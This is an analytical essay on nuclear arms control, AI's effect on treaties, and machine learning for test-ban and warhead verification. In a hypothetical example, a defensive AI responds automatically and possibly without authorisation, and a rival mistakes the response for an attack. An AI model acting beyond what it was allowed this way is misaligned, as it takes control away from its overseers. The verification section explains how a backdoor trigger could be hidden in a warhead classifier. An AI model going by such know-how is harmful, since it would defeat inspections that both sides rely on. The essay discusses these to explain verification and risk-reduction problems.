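When Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November 2026, their "declaration toward peace" covered nuclear weapons, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the powers of the International Criminal Court, according to the text in Mediafax's *Declarație comună după întâlnirea trilaterală Trump*. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on reducing risks and preventing proliferation, but set no timetable. The Korea Times reports that Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would continue to coordinate.

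The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the declaration a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the nuclear language "useful but woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He notes that the same three countries went further in 2022, when they also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and that they already have a dialogue through the five-power talks. He blames Trump for wasting several chances, including Putin's offer.

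Kimball is right that the declaration contains almost nothing new. But the five-power talks have achieved little in 16 years, and a smaller group whose leaders have met in person might do better, depending largely on what they discuss.

Kimball wants the five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. China would probably refuse. SIPRI counts only 34 deployed Chinese warheads, so a strict version of this promise would keep most of China's missiles without warheads while the United States kept 1,770 deployed.

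The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with a three-way agreement to notify launches, which would require little change from China because it already does this voluntarily. It also proposes a more ambitious step, a voluntary cap of 700 long-range missiles and bombers ready for use, the same number as in New START. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept an equal limit without giving anything up, but the cap would do little to stop its build-up. Each country could also still put more warheads on each missile.

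### Did AI cause any of this?

AI had very little to do with the collapse of the treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty two decades before ChatGPT appeared, and the later disputes were about a missile, troop deployments, surveillance flights and the war in Ukraine. Neither better AI nor less of it would have prevented or settled those disputes.

AI could make the treaties harder to replace, however, because a treaty limits things that inspectors can count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Inspectors couldn't tell the two apart from the outside, so experts developed a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable instrument can show what an AI system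 will do. Researchers are studying the inside of neural networks to find out, but they do not yet have methods that all experts would accept as proof.

Fujimoto and Benz also draw on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, it is digital, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

The seabed sensors, satellites and interceptors that AI could use to threaten a second strike are physical objects, so a treaty could limit them. It would be much harder to limit what software gets out of the sensor data. Suppose a treaty allowed each side 50 radar satellites, which could track 30 of a rival's 100 mobile launchers. If better software let the same satellites track 60, the number of hidden launchers would fall from 70 to 40 without any violation, and the rival might not find out.

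Better tracking could also make states less willing to share information. The 1991 START I treaty required the Soviet Union to base its mobile launchers in small declared areas. A government might now worry that a rival's software could follow its launchers from the moment they left such an area. China, which relies on mobile launchers and has never accepted such rules, would have good reason to object.

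### Would the leader accept limits?

A country that leads in a technology often sees little reason to limit it. The United States began deploying missiles with multiple, separately aimed warheads in 1970, before the Soviet Union had any. The two governments discussed a ban, but neither offered terms that the other would accept, and SALT I limited launchers without limiting the warheads on each one. Around 1975 the Soviet Union began deploying its own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and American planners came to fear that a Soviet strike could destroy their missiles in their silos. Kissinger, who had run the American negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple-warhead missiles.

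AI could follow the same course. CAISI estimated that the United States led China by only about eight months, so binding limits on both countries might serve the United States better than a short advantage. But American leaders will probably disagree if they expect their lead to grow. The United States has already voted against a general UN resolution on military AI.

Leaders sometimes accept limits on technology they are good at. American missile defences were arguably more advanced than Soviet ones in 1972, but many American officials doubted that they could stop a large attack, so the United States had little to lose by giving them up. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches have also been relatively easy to make, perhaps because few governments want to hand that decision to a machine. Armed forces do want better tracking of enemy missiles, so they would be much more reluctant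 to give it up.

### Bringing AI into nuclear talks

Ryabkov says nuclear risks can't be separated from the other factors that affect strategic stability, and that it would be rash to look only at nuclear weapons when new military technologies are appearing. He does not mention AI by name, but his approach would allow Russia to raise it, along with missile defence and conventional weapons.

A longer agenda could make agreement less likely. If the governments had an even chance of agreeing on each of three subjects, and nothing took effect until they had agreed on all three, the chance of a deal would be one in eight. A state that didn't want a treaty could keep adding subjects. But the agreements of 1972 show that two limits can be easier to accept together than separately. Russia and China might not agree to cap their missiles while the United States was free to build orbital interceptors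 and better tracking systems.

A more modest approach would be for states to agree on how they should behave. The first draft at the NPT conference called for human control over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks from emerging technologies, including "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces" and interference with command systems. Negotiators removed these passages, and the final draft proposed only discussions about the risks and benefits of new technologies.

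Entanglement would be an especially awkward subject for the United States, which is unlikely to promise to keep nuclear and conventional networks apart while it is connecting them. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon wants to connect its sensors and commanders across all the armed forces and use AI to help interpret the data, and that bringing nuclear command into this network is one of the plan's five main lines of work.

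Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for limits on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. They favour starting with confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by being more open with each other. For example, nuclear powers could tell each other whether they use AI to interpret early-warning data and what a person must check before an alarm reaches the leadership. Rivals couldn't verify these statements, and some would be false. But having to describe its safeguards to others might help a government notice that it lacks them.

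For now, Trump and Xi seem to be keeping AI separate from nuclear arms control. They discussed guardrails for AI at their own meeting in Shenzhen, but the declaration they signed with Putin doesn't mention AI. Russia, which wants nuclear talks to include new military technologies, took no part in the guardrail discussion.

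## Can machine learning verify arms control and test bans?

American and Russian inspectors no longer visit each other's missile bases, and China has never accepted such visits. Machine learning could do some of the inspectors' work from a distance by searching satellite images, ground vibrations and other data for signs of cheating. It has been tried longest in the search for secret nuclear tests.

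### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) already runs a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System. The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026).

Seismic stations record ground vibrations, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion of the same size shakes the ground in much the same way. But a well-sealed underground test may release nothing for them to find, so the search for such tests usually starts with seismic stations. The plan is for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations.

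Software first looks for signals at each station by comparing the strength of the vibrations over a short period with the average over a longer one. It records a detection if the ratio passes a threshold, then identifies the type of wave, or phase. P waves compress the rock and arrive first, while the slower S waves shake it from side to side. If P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and S waves at 4.5, a gap of 70 seconds between their arrivals puts the source about 720 kilometres away.

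The next step is to decide which detections at different stations came from the same event, and where and when it happened. The software produces a first list within an hour and a fuller one after six. Analysts then correct the list, remove false events and add missed ones. They record more than 130 events a day. An event normally needs detections at three or more primary stations to enter the official bulletin.

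The last question is whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and tends to produce strong P waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger S waves because two blocks of rock slide past each other. Depth also helps, since nobody can set off a bomb 50 kilometres underground. The CTBTO supplies the data and analysis, but governments decide whether a country has broken the treaty.

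### What machine learning adds

The CTBTO uses machine learning mostly to match detections to events. The older software tries many combinations of detections at points on a grid covering the Earth. A newer program, NET-VISA, calculates which set of events would best explain all the detections, including the false ones. It learns from the analysts' past decisions how often each station detects an event of a given size at a given distance. It also assumes events are more likely where earthquakes have happened before, but allows for a small chance of one anywhere, because a secret test might take place somewhere with few earthquakes.

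Analysts began using NET-VISA alongside the older software in January 2018. Over about the next 1,200 days, the number of events they recorded rose by 4.6 per cent, with no increase in seismic activity that would explain it. NET-VISA proposed 222,918 events in that time, but the analysts' full list contained only 160,470, so at least 28 per cent of its proposals were not on the list. The figure for the older software was at least 18 per cent. Some of NET-VISA's extra proposals were false, and some may have been real events that nobody reviewed. The program was still moving towards full operational use in 2023, according to *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023).

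Neural networks can improve the earlier step of recognising waves. In 2018, Stanford seismologists introduced PhaseNet, which they had trained on more than 600,000 recordings of earthquakes in northern California. On recordings not used in training, it found about 86 per cent of the P waves, and about 94 per cent of its P-wave detections were correct to within a tenth of a second. It did somewhat worse on S waves. These good results are for Californian earthquakes, and nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of small nuclear tests.

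Software can also look for signals that resemble those from an earlier event at the same place. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a research system that works from the full recordings instead of a list of detections, so it can use the detailed shape of each signal. Five events at North Korea's test site produced signals with very similar shapes. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin wrote in a 2020 report that such comparisons may reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. A new site would have no earlier test to compare with.

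The case for automation is strongest for very small events. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so monitoring one unit lower would give analysts about ten times as much work. Software could sort through most of these events and leave the suspicious ones to the analysts.

### The test China may have carried out

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American arms-control official, said that China had secretly carried out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban.

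The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, seemed to contradict him the same day, saying that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later, Floyd said it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT on the date in question. Both statements can be true, because the network can detect events too small to identify. Floyd said it could identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far below that level.

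*US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Al Arabiya, 2026) reports that the signals came from PS23, a station in Kazakhstan. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the source at Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 kilometres from the station, and its magnitude at 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that he declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence.

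A common formula for explosions in hard rock is *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in thousands of tons. A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tons. This estimate is rough, because the formula comes from much larger explosions and the constant depends on the rock. If the true magnitude were 0.3 higher, the yield would be about 14 tons.

The yield could be much larger if China had used decoupling, exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy turns into seismic waves. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling had reduced the apparent yield of a test in salt by a factor of 70, and that in other rock the factor would be 20 to 40. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock. A test with an apparent yield of 10 tons could therefore have had an actual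 yield of 200 to 400 tons, large enough to help China improve its weapon designs.

The German research institute SWP uses these figures in SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026). Others are more cautious.

| | Yield, if it was an explosion | What was it? |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | 10 tons apparent yield, more if decoupled | A nuclear test |
| CTBTO | Far below 500 tons | Impossible to say from this data alone |
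| Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring foundation | Tens of tons, or hundreds to 1,000 if decoupled | Perhaps an explosion, perhaps natural |
| Christopher Wright, an independent analyst | A few to several tons | Possibly a chemical explosion |
| SWP | 10 tons, or 200 to 400 if decoupled | Two explosions, probably nuclear, but not proven |

SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear test, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But it gets that yield by assuming that China used decoupling, which is part of what the United States needs to prove. Without decoupling the yield is about 10 tons, which chemical explosives could easily produce.

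SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. In that case both events should have happened in the same place, but Floyd's coordinates for them are about 59 kilometres apart. This distance makes the double signal weak evidence of a test, though it doesn't rule out a collapse, because Floyd gave no margins of error and NORSAR says the location is uncertain.

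### Could better algorithms settle it?

Better software can find more seismic events. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov reprocessed data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for a large area around Lop Nur, using software that compared the recordings with those of 76 earlier events. This method is older than neural networks, but Kitov says it can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. An array's sensitivity improves roughly with the square root of the number of sensors, so the same gain from hardware would take about 100 times as many sensors.

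The official bulletin listed one event in the area during those three days, while Kitov's software found 30. Most of the 30 happened in the daytime, which suggests that many were mining blasts. Kitov doesn't say whether any of them matches the signals at 09:18, and analysts haven't checked the list. His results show that the bulletin misses many small events, but they don't show that any of these was a nuclear test.

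Finding so many events also increases the risk of false alarms. Ten events a day is about 3,650 a year in this one region. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1 per cent of them as nuclear tests, it would produce about 37 false alarms a year. If China carried out one real test a year and the classifier detected it, only about one warning in 38 would be right. A classifier that only separated explosions from earthquakes would do much worse, because it would also flag blasts at the mines.

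Training data is another obstacle. In a column for RCTWG (2026), a tsunami preparedness group in California, the seismologist Lori Dengler wrote that ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times as strong as those from the 2020 event, so a classifier trained on these tests might not recognise a small or decoupled one. Larger events are easier to classify. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests.

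The United States is trying to fill part of this gap. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, as The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The explosion imitated a decoupled test in a tunnel (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). One experiment can't teach software how a decoupled test would look at every site, but it should help because real examples are so rare.

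More data on the 2020 event would probably help much more than a better algorithm. Dando says the ratio of P to S waves fits an explosion, but the signal was weak and he had good data from only one station. Some earthquakes produce a similar ratio when recorded from one direction. A second station in another direction could show whether the P waves were strong there too, and no software can recover that information from the first station's recording.

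China probably has the data. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Stone, 2026) reports that the country's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, and that the geophysicist Paul Richards wants other countries to encourage China to share the relevant recordings. Persuading China may be difficult. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 American report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors. If China released recordings, foreign experts would also need to check that nobody had altered them.

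Even perfect seismic data might leave doubt about whether an explosion was nuclear. Inspectors could look for radioactive material and find hidden cavities by measuring gravity and electrical resistance. But the CTBTO can't send them until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it. The monitoring network needs money as well as better software, and SWP reported in August 2026 that the United States had not yet paid its contribution for the year.

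Machine learning is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute over 22 June 2020. It would be more useful for making future tests harder to hide. It could find suspicious signals soon enough for governments to collect other evidence, such as radioactive gases, which may be detectable for only days or weeks.

### Counting launchers from space

Governments have used satellites to verify treaties since SALT I, which banned deliberate concealment that would hinder verification. Silos are the easiest launchers to count, because they take a long time to build and don't move. Software that compared new images with old ones could check a whole country for construction and show analysts where to look. It could do much the same for missile submarines, which spend years in a few known shipyards and must return to known ports.

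Satellite images don't show whether a closed silo holds a missile or how many warheads a missile carries. A rival could dig extra silos as decoys or leave some empty. Satellites are therefore good at checking limits on launchers but poor at checking limits on warheads.

Mobile launchers are harder to count. Suppose a treaty allows 100 launchers, and software finds 95 per cent of real ones but also mistakes eight other trucks for launchers. A country with exactly 100 would appear to have 103 and could face a false accusation of cheating. Analysts could remove many of the false matches by hand, but an accused country would still want to see the images, and the accuser might not want to reveal how good its satellites are.

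Images of activity can be harder to interpret than images of weapons, so software that detected every new tunnel at a test site might still be unable to identify what the tunnels were for. After the accusation against China, the Center for Strategic and International Studies examined pictures of Lop Nur from 2020. Its *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that they neither supported nor disproved the American claim. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, thinks that two shafts China has dug there in the past few years are most likely for nuclear tests. But SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

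### Inspections without inspectors

Some arms-control researchers have proposed replacing on-site inspections with satellite imaging, with the cooperation of the country being checked. Under START I, each side could ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could count them. Under a new agreement, one government could also name a few silos, and the other would have a few hours to open their lids while a satellite passed overhead. Machine learning could compare the pictures with earlier ones and look for signs of tampering.

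Remote checks would avoid Russia's objection to letting Americans into its nuclear sites, and would be cheaper and quicker than sending a team. But a country could drive the same launcher to two bases and show it twice, so the displays would have to happen at the same time or each launcher would need a tag that is hard to copy. Remote checks could replace only part of what New START's inspectors did, because satellites couldn't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

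Cameras and seals inside a storage site could fill some of the gap, and software could raise an alarm when somebody moved a container. The main risk is that the host could feed the system false pictures. A camera can sign each image with a secret code so any later change is obvious, but that doesn't help if someone puts a screen in front of the lens. Inspectors would probably still need to visit occasionally to check the equipment.

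### Is it a warhead?

A treaty that limited stored warheads, or required states to dismantle them, would need a way to confirm that a container holds a real warhead. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. Inspectors can't look inside, because the design is secret and could help another country build a better bomb.

Plutonium and uranium give off radiation that reveals a lot about what is in a container, including details the owner wants to hide. Engineers therefore use an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002.

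The device can check for a few attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. This check is simple, but a lump of plutonium that isn't a warhead might pass. The device can also compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A template is harder to fool, but the device then contains secret data, and the inspector has to be sure that the original warhead was real. One solution is to let the inspector choose that warhead at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to arm those with fakes.

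A trained classifier could make these comparisons more reliable. Radiation readings vary with the container, the surroundings and the age of the material, so a fixed rule might reject a real warhead. A classifier could learn which differences matter. It might also combine several weak measurements, so that the device needs less time or less sensitive data.

Training a warhead classifier is difficult because a country has only a handful of warhead designs and would be reluctant to provide thousands of measurements of them. Engineers could train the classifier on simulations, but these might leave out oddities of real weapons. With so few examples, the classifier could also learn to recognise the wrong thing, such as a storage site's background radiation if all the genuine warheads came from that site.

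### Who would trust the model?

The inspector worries that the host has rigged the information barrier to show a green light for a fake warhead, and the host worries that it will leak secrets. If the device is simple, both sides can examine its circuits and code beforehand. They could also build ten copies, let the inspector choose some to take apart, and use one of the others.

A neural network is much harder to check, because no expert can read its learned values the way they read ordinary code. The host might secretly train it to approve any object when a particular weak radiation source is nearby. If the trigger appeared in one test condition in a million, an inspector who tried 1,000 random conditions would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Studying the network's values might not help the inspector much, and the host might refuse to share them, because a network trained on real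 warheads could reveal details of their design.

Physicists have proposed a way to avoid this problem without machine learning. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. The inspector sends neutrons through an object to a grid of detectors. The host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand, so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total, such as 1,000. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector, the host loads that detector with 700. When the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 on every detector, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 450 neutrons through to that detector would bring its total to 1,150.

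The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead already accepted as real. A host who had prepared one set for the fake would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and about a one in 1,000 chance of escaping ten rounds. This approach seems more promising for a treaty than a neural network, because each side can understand why it works even if it doesn't trust the other.

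Trust is less of an obstacle when machine learning only helps with the search. If software points to a suspicious signal or a new silo, other countries can examine the recording or image themselves. But if a government accuses a rival based on a secret model's high score, other countries have to trust both the model and the government. Dengler guesses that AI is one reason the 2020 event has come up again as a possible test. If she is right, the United States would strengthen its case by publishing the analysis, since other seismologists could then run it on known earthquakes to see how often it is wrong.

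Governments' goals also affect how they judge evidence. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 partly because it doubted that anyone could verify the treaty. China calls the current accusation a pretext for new American tests. Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, but a government that wanted to test or avoid inspections could always demand more certainty than any method can provide.

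### When verification helps an attacker

Software that counts mobile launchers to verify a treaty could also help an attacker destroy them in a war. The main difference is that verification requires an accurate total, which is still useful a month later, while an attacker needs to know where each launcher is now. States could therefore agree to exchange images only after a delay long enough for the launchers to have moved.

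Governments could also hide most launcher locations from each other. A government could give its rival a list of all its launchers with each location encrypted, then reveal only the few locations that the rival chose to check. The rival could confirm that the government hadn't changed those entries since handing over the list, but wouldn't learn the other locations. This works well for checking a declared list, though it can't detect launchers that the government left off.

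Neither measure removes the danger entirely, because a model trained to recognise launchers can still do so after the inspection ends. Displays for satellites would be especially useful for training, since they would provide clear images of launchers that the owner had confirmed were real. A state could limit this by displaying launchers only in the open at a few known places, which would make the images less useful for training software to find launchers hidden under trees or netting.

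Armed forces will develop such software for war anyway, so refusing to use it for treaties would not keep launchers safe. The risk of a treaty depends on how much it adds to what a rival already knows. It would add very little about American silos. China, with its mobile launchers, would take a greater risk by agreeing to the same displays and would have reason to ask for something in return.

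## Which nuclear-risk work is worth doing whatever AI becomes?

New limits on weapons would need years of diplomacy, and some would need instruments that nobody has built yet. If AI transforms the world within five years, much of that work may come too late. Some people who want to prevent global catastrophes therefore think donors and researchers should focus less on nuclear risk and more on AI.

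### Fewer years to pay off

A commenter in an online discussion, *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects*, argues that nuclear war threatens us for fewer years if AI comes soon. The commenter expects safe AI to greatly reduce the danger of catastrophes in general. If AI went badly, a hotline between presidents wouldn't help much. Either way, the long-term outcome would depend on AI, and nuclear work would matter mainly in the years before it arrived.

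Let *p* be the yearly chance of nuclear war and *r* the share by which a measure reduces it. Over *n* years, the measure lowers the chance of a war by

(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 per cent and the measure cuts it by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, the measure averts about 0.5 percentage points of risk over five years (0.991⁵ − 0.99⁵) and about 2.3 points over 30 years. In this illustration, shortening the horizon from 30 years to five removes about four-fifths of the measure's value.

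A measure loses even more of its effect if it takes longer to start working. The table shows how many percentage points of risk the same measure averts at each delay.

| When the measure takes effect | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| After 4 years | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| After 10 years | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Cutting the horizon from 30 years to 15 reduces the value of the immediate measure by about 40 per cent and the value of the ten-year measure by about 70 per cent.

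In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Part of the gap is due to different definitions, since the institute's requires AI to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

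### More danger in each year

The sum above assumes that AI doesn't change the yearly risk, but Hendrycks and colleagues think AI developments could make a great-power conflict more likely. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says that a false intelligence report produced by AI brought the United States and China close to war that spring, during American operations against Iran. A commenter on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* guesses, with low confidence, that AI-linked risks could make up most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years.

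If AI tripled the yearly risk to 3 per cent, a measure that cut the yearly risk by a tenth would lower the total risk over five years by 1.3 percentage points. At the original 1 per cent, the same reduction would take 15 years. A short but dangerous period can therefore justify nuclear work that takes effect quickly.

The argument for doing less also assumes that nuclear danger ends when powerful AI arrives. The danger could end if one state came to dominate the others, or if AI helped states disarm. But if several states have powerful AI and none dominates, they will probably still have nuclear weapons the following year. The 30-year column might then be the right one even if AI arrives in 2032. A nuclear war before AI arrives could also affect how AI turns out. The commenter who made the argument about fewer years worries that such a war might lead to AI with worse values.

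It's harder to say whether 1 per cent a year is realistic. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. They estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, or about 0.25 per cent a year, and the median superforecaster said 1 per cent. These estimates exclude smaller nuclear wars, so the chance of any nuclear war must be higher. At 0.25 per cent a year, our measure would avert about 0.1 percentage points of risk over five years and 0.7 over 30.

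Participants also thought that six policies together would halve the risk. If all six were equally effective and worked independently, each would reduce it by about 11 per cent, close to the tenth in our calculation. But nuclear experts may overrate the policies their own field recommends, and nobody can check these estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites an earlier set of estimates in which the highest was four million times the lowest. We therefore base the ranking below more on how the measures work, and how soon, than on estimates of the risk.

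### Hotlines and military channels

A hotline lets one government explain or ask about an accident before the other responds. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks reports that Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and that Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. We can't tell whether any of these messages prevented a war, but governments kept using the line, which suggests they found it valuable.

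The record between the United States and China is worse. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response. That may take days, while a missile takes half an hour to arrive.

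Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents proposals by Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Jiang wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and another country mistakes the response for an attack. The first country could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

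Later in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. If both governments decided in advance which officers could answer and what they could say without asking their leaders, that would help more with the problem Freeman describes than equipment, which will not solve it. Even a reply of "we didn't order this and are investigating" might delay retaliation.

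A hotline cannot stop two AI systems that attack each other within seconds. An attacker could also use it to pass off the first stage of a real attack as an accident. An officer who receives such a message should therefore check the sensors rather than take it as proof that nothing is wrong.

Experts in the survey also considered a secure communication network for all nuclear-armed states. Connecting nine governments in pairs would take 36 lines, and some of them barely talk to each other. A shared network could let India and Pakistan, or North Korea and the United States, use the same equipment and the same checks on who is calling. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient system of this kind.

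No state can set up a hotline alone. The technical work might take months, but the politics can take much longer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, and that China has never had such an experience. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests an easier first step. One country could share its assessment of a particular AI system's dangers, and the other could comment on or correct it.

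### Launch notifications

Announcing a missile test in advance makes a rival less likely to mistake it for an attack. The United States and China still have no agreement to notify each other of tests. They could negotiate one in the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. Meanwhile, any state can send notices on its own, as China has done for some tests, and the notices help immediately.

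Suppose a country tests 20 missiles a year and announces 19. Its rivals then have one unexplained launch instead of 20, though that one will look more suspicious because they expected a notice. Notices also have to reach the people watching the radar, and Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch did not. If states used a standard format for notices, warning software could compare each launch with the announced time and path and show the result to an officer.

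A state can easily stop sending notifications. In 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. But War on the Rocks points out that breaking an established habit can itself be a warning. Notifications also hardly weaken deterrence, because a state can announce a test without revealing how it would fight a war.

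### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for ways a country's own nuclear weapons could be launched by accident, by mistake or without permission, and recommends fixes. The United States completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, fail-safe reviews and crisis-communication networks scored highest among the six risk-reduction policies, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*.

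AI gives reviewers more to examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the United States assess AI in nuclear command for problems such as automation bias, invented information and flaws that hackers could exploit. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He suggests breaking nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps and looking for the risk in each.

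Reviewers could trace the path a false alarm would take from the satellite to the president. At each step they would ask what the software does, whether an officer can see the original data, and what happens if the officer does nothing. They could then feed fabricated data into a copy of the warning system and count how often people catch it. Such a test would cost little compared with new weapons, and it might reveal that two supposedly independent sensors rely on the same AI model.

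A government can start a review without trusting anyone else, and simple repairs could take effect within a year or two. The main weakness is secrecy, because officials can ignore an embarrassing report if nobody outside the government sees it. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check them. This would be easier in the United States than in North Korea, where a review might be needed more. A single review would also go out of date quickly if the armed forces kept replacing their models.

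### Ending reliance on launch on warning

If leaders plan to wait until a warhead explodes before retaliating, a false alarm caused by a person or an AI system is much less likely to start a war. Kimball recommends that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president alone could order this change, and new instructions and training might take months.

George H. W. Bush set an encouraging precedent for acting alone in September 1991, when he took American bombers and some missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Relations were unusually good then, so another president shouldn't count on such a quick response. But fewer accidental launches would benefit everyone even if no rival followed suit.

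If the United States waited out a nuclear attack before retaliating, it could lose the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles. But if two-thirds of the warheads it assigns to submarines were at sea, roughly 600 would survive, enough to devastate any attacker. The risk that the first explosions might kill the president or cut off communications is more serious than the usual objection to waiting, which is that losing missiles in their silos weakens deterrence. A state that intends to wait therefore also needs protected deputies and communications that would survive the attack.

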